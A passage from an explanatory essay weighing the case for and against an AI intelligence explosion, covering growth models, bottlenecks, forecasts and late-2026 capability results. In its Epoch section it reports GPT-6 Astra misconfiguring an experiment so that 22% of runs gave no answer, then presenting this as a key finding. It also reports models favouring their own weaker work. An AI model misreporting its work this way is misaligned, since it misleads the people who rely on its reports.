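| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | About 3,900-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months | About a millionfold |

A tenfold speed-up within about three years would still be extraordinary. But with λ at 0.6, r would have to stay above 1 while AI became a million times as efficient, and it's much less certain that software can improve that much. Eth and Davidson think there is significant room for improvement, because the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood.

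Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some past improvements worked well only because computing power was growing. For example, the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is much better than older designs when trained with a lot of computing power, but only slightly better when trained with a little. If computing power were fixed, such discoveries might be rarer, which would lower r. But most estimates leave out progress made after a model's main training, and including it would raise r.

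### More AI workers or cleverer ones

In all these calculations, the AI workforce grows because the same computers can run more copies of a researcher whose intelligence stays the same. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He sees the model as something like a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful than making it more efficient.

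The distinction matters because, as Ho and Whitfill observe, even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one who is twice as clever. If the number is very large, the true r could be much higher than the estimates. But intelligence has plausibly increased more slowly than efficiency, and measuring progress by intelligence would give a lower r.

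A related problem is that the estimates of r mostly measure reductions in the computing power needed to train AI, which let a developer build a more capable system with the same computers. To run more copies of a system on those computers, the developer needs to reduce the computing power each copy uses. To use these estimates, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable.

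Tadepalli (2026) tries to separate efficiency from capability in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many different tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on them with a given amount of computing power.

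Neither kind of progress can produce an explosion alone. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes infinitely efficient at them. People still have to do the other 10%, and if no task can take the place of another, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. Licklider's clerical machine would have had the same kind of limit. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

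Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year, while the number of research staff at leading developers doubles about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.07 for efficiency, barely above 1.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. After allowing for how far some research tasks can substitute for others, he gets an r of 3.45. In this model, AI doesn't have to automate everything, as long as the share of work left for people shrinks fast enough.

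All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them:

| Which kinds of progress were fast enough? | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurred | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely than capability to prevent an explosion. Whether an explosion happens depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest improvement and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

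Tadepalli's objection partly applies to his own model. The model treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with fewer resources, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction would still equal one brilliant choice. Some forecasters expect AI to become much better than any human at judging which ideas are worth trying. The model can represent this only as a gain in efficiency, so it could fail to predict an explosion that began that way. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and it can't represent what would happen once AI did all the research.

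## The case that self-improvement will stay gradual

Sceptics think the growth equation leaves out most of what slows real research down. Some deny that AI progress would keep speeding up once AI did the research. Others accept that it would speed up but think it would reach a limit. That limit might still be very high. If AI progress became ten times as fast and then got no faster, there would be no singularity, but each year would bring what now takes a decade.

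### Ideas get harder to find

Chips are the usual example of a technology that has improved at a steady rate. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern that engineers call Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They divided the rate of improvement by the number of researchers to get research productivity, and found that it had fallen nearly everywhere they looked:

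| What researchers were improving | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% |
| Seeds for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% |
| Survival of people with cancer or heart disease | About 5% |
| Products of individual American companies, on average | About 10% |
| The American economy as a whole, since the 1930s | About 5% |

New fields open up as old ones run out of ideas, but they haven't made up for the decline within the old ones. Electric power followed steam, and semiconductors followed both. Yet the last row shows that research effort in the whole economy has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity has grown no faster than before.

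These figures don't settle whether AI could accelerate its own progress, because r also depends on how fast the technology improved. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8%, so r was about 35/6.8, or 5. With r that high, progress would have sped up enormously if chips could have done their own research. In the economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by roughly 1% or 2%, so r was below 0.5, which is too low for progress to accelerate, even though research productivity fell at a similar rate in both cases.

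A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether a constant percentage rate is a sensible standard. According to the comment, chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips over 30 million times as dense. Doubling it again adds far more transistors than the first doubling did, so it is unsurprising that this takes more people.

Some of the growing difficulty may also be specific to humans. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier research that found inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn before discovering anything new. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original has learned.

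Diminishing returns would therefore prevent sustained acceleration if r for AI software is below 1. Estimates so far are mostly around or above 1, so the objection could be right but is unproven.

### When experiments need computing power

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas to test. A developer with plenty of researchers and few chips could have the researchers choose experiments more carefully and try ideas on small models first. If that worked, economists would call labour and computing power *substitutes*, because more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. But if every promising idea has to pass a large and expensive test, a hundred times as many researchers would only lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Labour and computing power would then be *complements*, because more of one is of little use without more of the other.

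The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs lies between these extremes. If labour L and computing power K start out equally important, a standard formula for total research effort is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose that K and L are both 1 to begin with, and the developer then adds AI researchers without adding any chips. Research effort would increase by these factors:

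| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 35 | About 3,200 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. A company that could substitute computing power for researchers should have bought much more of it per employee. The four companies did, and the resulting estimate was 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of chips needn't stop an explosion.

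Whitfill and Wu then replaced their measure of raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

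So the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models, and the data can't show whether they must. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for the computing power each company used in research. They assumed that each company's research always used a third as much computing power as its training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

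The first estimate is fragile too. It drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently, which would make researchers and computing complements. But even at 0.89, computing would hardly be a bottleneck in practice. By the formula above, unlimited researchers could still increase research effort about 325-fold before the shortage of chips stopped them.

Researchers already learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. But this is a one-off gain unless AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) suggests that may be hard, because an AI researcher with a small budget might test a discovery like the transformer, whose benefits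 appear only at large scale, and discard it.

Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need to grow this way. If they do, and σ is near zero, the shortage of computing power prevents acceleration. If σ is only somewhat below 1, the shortage still sets a limit, but that limit could be very high. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers could also run short of data, or of computing power for training.

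### The slowest remaining task

As Tadepalli pointed out, AI that did 90% of research instantly could make the whole at most ten times as fast if people still had to do the rest. The general rule is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. Computer designers call it Amdahl's law.

| Share of work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
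|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Once AI is a hundred times as fast as people at 90% of the work, speeding it up further brings almost no benefit. Expanding the share of work it can do helps far more, since going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times. The slowest task therefore limits acceleration without preventing it, and the limit rises each time AI takes over a task from people. Chan and colleagues say that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, though they call the evidence for this indirect.

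The table also gives a reason to be careful with early evidence. If AI did half of all research instantly, the work would go only twice as fast. Most of the gain comes with the last few tasks, so a modest early speedup wouldn't show that AI will never speed up research much. But those tasks may be the hardest to automate, and some might never go faster. A company might always want a person to approve a billion-dollar training run, for example.

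### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of chips and no work left for people, each round of self-improvement would take time, because each system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He argues that it is the most important factor in whether growth could end in a finite-time singularity, but the usual equations leave it out because they treat progress as continuous.

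Real feedback happens in steps, though they are sometimes too short to notice. When a microphone picks up sound from its loudspeaker, the noise gets louder each time the sound travels from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, whereas a step in AI can last months or years.

Two invented AI projects, both starting with an ability of 10, show the difference this makes. In the first, each round of improvement takes six months and squares the ability. In the second, each round adds 1 but takes half as long as the round before.

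| Round | First project: finished after | Ability | Second project: finished after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 100 | 6 months | 11 |
| 2 | 12 months | 10,000 | 9 months | 12 |
| 3 | 18 months | 100 million | 10.5 months | 13 |
| 4 | 24 months | 10 million billion | 11.25 months | 14 |

The first project never reaches a singularity, although it looks far more explosive. Only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date, and each one leaves its ability finite. The second project can fit infinitely many rounds into its first 12 months, so its ability exceeds every finite level before the year is over.

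Ord proves that this holds generally. When progress comes in rounds, there is a singularity only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit. Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that stay too long. The length of each round has to approach zero, and do so quickly. If the rounds took 12 months, 6, 4, 3, with the nth taking 12/n, about 12,000 of them would fit into the first ten years. But their total length would still grow without limit, so there would be no singularity.

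In the simple growth equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord's A log A equation was a narrow exception. But once each round has a minimum length, growth can generally stay faster than exponential indefinitely without becoming infinite.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But improving how developers train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick improvements change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out unless the slow ones continued too.

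He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases:

1. Growth speeds up as AI takes over the research and each round gets shorter.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length, and AI then improves at a very high but constant percentage rate.
3. Progress levels off near some limit, which might come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or the training data, and might be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

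Generation time thus limits acceleration but doesn't rule it out. If each round doubles efficiency, shortening the rounds from a year to a month raises growth from twofold to about 4,000-fold a year. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, partly because safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much.

His results also make forecasts from current data less certain. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. A measured r above 1 is some evidence that AI could accelerate its own progress, but r could change later, and a few years of data can't show whether it will. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times.

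A curve that heads for infinity might also mean less than it seems to. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests, but that system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### Friction in large projects

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, believed that the more scientists learned about intelligence, the harder further progress would become. He called this the complexity brake. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses the idea in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* and quotes a summary of it that also says patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence of slowing progress because they give a major invention like the transistor the same weight as a minor one. Allen's argument is also about understanding intelligence, but developers have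 improved AI enormously without understanding it very well.

Lambert's own argument is about how complicated it has become to build a leading language model. He expects AI to do most of the engineering and many routine experiments, and he thought 2026 would be a year of very rapid progress. But he thinks each round of self-improvement will lose some of its benefit to friction, so in hindsight AI progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential.

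Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without making the model worse at something else. He reckons that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1–3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about software that would design neural networks automatically, but such software never changed his job.

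The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI research has plenty of results that a computer can check and that reflect general ability. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could even test whether an AI trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods developed for narrow tasks also tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

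Patel also answers the worry about data. A study he helped pay for compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without subject expertise. If that is right, AI could do this work too.

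One of Patel's critics objected that somebody still has to choose what to measure, and that this is most of the work. Experience with current agents supports the critic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tackled questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't respond well to feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed. This is a serious weakness in a researcher, though the experiment can't show how long it will last.

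Lambert's next source of friction is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. An AI manager might do better, but Lambert expects AI to run into the same problem soon, because agents based on similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Salvaggio also thinks self-improvement needs more variety than copies of one system can provide.

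In the growth equation, this friction would lower λ. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.6 and β stayed at 0.4, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress would slow. But Lambert hasn't estimated λ, so it isn't clear whether the friction is strong enough to do this.

Finally, people within AI companies compete for computing power, and company leaders decide who gets it. Lambert admits that this slows research only a little. But he doubts that any company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power and let them experiment on their own. A company might be more willing if smaller experiments had already succeeded and it feared that a competitor would go first.

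### Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejected the idea in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long on the sea floor. People with extremely high IQs seldom solve the world's great problems, because most of what people can do depends on the knowledge and tools of their civilisation. So in his view, a better brain wouldn't enable a machine to set off an intelligence explosion on its own.

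Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved for a very different way of life but can still cope with problems our ancestors never met, while chimpanzee brains can't. Chollet's point about civilisation is also a weaker objection than it was. Today's models learn from much of what civilisation has written down, and a developer could run millions of copies that work together, more like a new scientific community than a lone genius.

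Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace even though its resources grow exponentially. This fits the data on chips and crops. But better science doesn't quickly produce more scientists, who take more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas more efficient AI software lets a developer run more AI researchers the same day. Chollet's examples therefore show that returns diminish, but not what happens when a field's output adds directly to its workforce.

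The philosopher David Thorstad made a more cautious case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the prediction that AI will quickly become many times as intelligent as people needs strong evidence, because growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time. He thinks diminishing returns and bottlenecks make this unlikely, and that the usual arguments don't provide the evidence. Chalmers, for instance, noted that Turing could design much more than an average person. Even if that shows a high return to intelligence at one level, it doesn't show that the return would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

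Thorstad also argued that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially, but chess programs have gained Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, at a fairly steady rate. One reply, drawn from Ord's discussion of measurement, is that the apparent rate of improvement depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gained 400 points every decade would improve linearly in points but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is a more correct measure of chess strength.

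This greatly weakens the chess example, but it doesn't show that intelligence would accelerate on any scale people care about. Thorstad is right that Good's and Chalmers's arguments were too weak to establish an explosion. Researchers have since estimated r directly, the kind of evidence he asked for, but those estimates are too uncertain to establish an explosion either. Acceleration also wouldn't have to be endless to leave people far behind. If r stayed above 1 for only ten doublings of efficiency, AI software would become about a thousand times as efficient.

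### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that an explosion could happen but thinks the evidence is too weak to call it likely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He meant that AI would make something like ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed amount of computing power, and roughly fixed data, much more efficiently. His median date for full automation is 2040.

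Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil's forecast has moved toward Kokotajlo's. When Patel interviewed Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they expected AI with the full range of human abilities to take another three decades. By November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's lower probability was high enough that the world needed a serious plan.

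## Where machines exceed people at the end of 2026, and where they do not

Erdil and Kokotajlo based their forecasts on the abilities AI already has, which vary enormously between kinds of work. In November 2026 an AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own office work, and none did any task to the standard it expects of its staff.

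### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide exactly. Mathematicians have long had a good estimate of how many primes there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a condition that puts a very tight limit on the estimate's error. For any x above about 2,700, the error has to be less than

√x × ln x / 8π

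There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula limits the error there to about 1.1 million. The actual error is only about 38,000, but no amount of counting could rule out an error above the formula's limit at some larger number.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof-checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day and explains the checks:

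- Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

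*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of his contribution. He set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided Claude to a more realistic setting where those ideas might work again. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His example of Claude's contribution involves an older proof of a similar theorem, which depends on counting how many times over an expression equals zero at the same point. An equivalent of this repetition is hard to find in the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be: about a thousand operations for a sum of a million terms.

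So an expert chose the approach, and the model did much of the hardest work. Alpöge is the only witness, and his employer sells Claude, which gives him a reason to overstate the model's role. But he also had an obvious reason to claim more of the credit for himself.

Nobody can yet read the proof in the ordinary way. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the AI's proof of a weaker result from October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This result limits the error to roughly x raised to some fixed power below 1, while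 the full hypothesis makes that power ½.

People contributed much less to most of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Retraction Watch reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post, *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a smaller release in August, for which the model found the arguments and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. At OpenAI's customer prices, finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

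The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received in October, which is better than it sounds because people had left those problems open. But comparing the model with people on open problems is unfair to people, because it leaves out everything they have already solved. It also tests only whether a machine can answer questions, and choosing good questions is a large part of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence than a long list of obscure problems, because many of the best mathematicians over 167 years had wanted to prove it.

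People were still attempting proofs without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft proof by one of them, Alessandro Maria Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to diagnose patients in simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, which the company published in *Science* in October, comparing MAI-DxO with physicians. Both had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

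The physicians were generalists, and on the very hard cases they could use reference materials. In an earlier version of the comparison, Microsoft's 2025 preprint, the 21 generalists couldn't use a search engine or ask a colleague, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Those physicians averaged 20% on 304 of the journal's cases, and the AI scored between 80% and 85.5%. The two studies may differ in other ways, but some of the physicians' disadvantage in 2025 probably came from having to work from memory.

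But most of the gap remained even when physicians could look things up. Specialists would be a fairer comparison on the very hard cases, since a hospital wouldn't leave such patients to a generalist working alone. The result on typical cases is more relevant to everyday medicine, but physicians got a surprising share of them wrong, more than half. Either doctors misdiagnose emergency patients alarmingly often, or they do worse in a simulation because they lack things they rely on, for example seeing and examining the patient. Microsoft was also testing its own product. The study is good evidence that AI is better than generalists at diagnosing from written information, but it didn't compare AI with the best diagnosticians or with a hospital team.

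### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can do work that somebody has paid for. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 projects, which came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in all, an average of $600 each. They cover fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

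| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The best at the index's launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center had also given the models better scaffolds, so not all of the rise from 2.5% came from better models. Anthropic published the November figure when it released Fable 5.2. In the same table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both scored about 21%, so the record was well above most leading models' scores.

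A score of 41.3% might be closer to human performance than it sounds. If a second, equally good freelancer did all 240 projects and there were no ties, evaluators would presumably prefer the original work about half the time, so the second freelancer would score about 50%. But this is a comparison with a typical paid professional, and nobody has asked the world's best architects and animators to do these projects.

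The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, in which an employee often has to find out what the task is before starting it. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

AI does much worse when it has to piece the task together from scattered information. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, consists of projects that would take several weeks and draw on thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, the best model tested, met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. No model met even half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks.

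### Epoch AI's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch's graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

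A careful employee would have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

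Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and that no model reached the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models, however, analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

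An average of 82% can easily go with no acceptable work at all. Suppose an employer will accept a piece of work only if it meets all of ten requirements, and that an AI's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, but the table shows why AI can improve steadily for a long time without becoming reliable enough to replace anyone. It also suggests that that reliability could then come quickly.

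Epoch's result looks worse for AI partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and her colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If researchers remove each task that a model masters, the test will contain only tasks that models have not mastered.

### Why the results differ so much

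AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checks help developers train a model and help the model detect its own mistakes while it works. But these checks can miss a lot. In programming, according to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Long tasks are harder because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it catches and corrects nine in ten mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left uncorrected rises to 90%. This may be why AI could help produce a proof as long as Alpöge's and still fail at a week of office work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files of code, and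 one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof, whereas no program can check a research plan that way.

The Riemann hypothesis also needs very little context, since it can be stated in a few lines, whereas an office worker has to know what colleagues agreed last month and which of two conflicting spreadsheets is right.

Judging what matters may be the hardest skill to teach a machine. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't identify any of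 them on its own.

Strengths also differ between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Barriers or delays

Past forecasts are a reason to expect these weaknesses to shrink, because most of them underestimated AI's progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

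Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters too. Mowshowitz reports that just beforehand, Metaculus users expected a proof in 2035, though some of them probably hadn't updated their predictions for a while. Afterwards, bettors put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 at over 50%, up from 5%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

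However, people mostly score forecasts about things that are easy to measure, where AI has improved fastest, so forecasters who were wrong about FrontierMath may not be equally wrong about taste. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because people judge the results and the best score still rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Results on Epoch's two tests are mixed. If the tests are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% within a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% even though its newer model was one of the two at the top of Epoch's index. Most of the weak areas therefore look temporary, but it is less clear how long AI will take to learn to judge its own work where nothing can check it.

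### Why this is not superintelligence

A superintelligence would greatly outperform the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. AI may already do this in parts of mathematics. It has beaten generalists in medicine and is approaching typical professionals in freelance work, but it still falls short of ordinary staff at Epoch.

Combining the best model for each task wouldn't close these gaps, because there are some tasks no model yet does well enough. Most jobs also mix tasks AI does superbly with tasks it does badly. An AI that could prove any theorem but couldn't tell which results matter would need help judging them. For now that help usually comes from a person, who may be much worse at proving theorems.

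## Whether a person still adds anything to a stronger machine

A person who helps a stronger machine may correct some of its mistakes, but may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Researchers have tested whether the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, whether they do better than the person alone, and whether the person becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people who use it depends mostly on whether the pair can still do better than the machine alone.

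### Computer-assisted chess

Chess players have the longest experience of this. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov tried what he called "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He hoped the computers would handle the calculation and leave the players free to think about strategy. He drew 3–3 with the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier when neither had a computer. Kasparov was better at calculating, and the computers removed that advantage.

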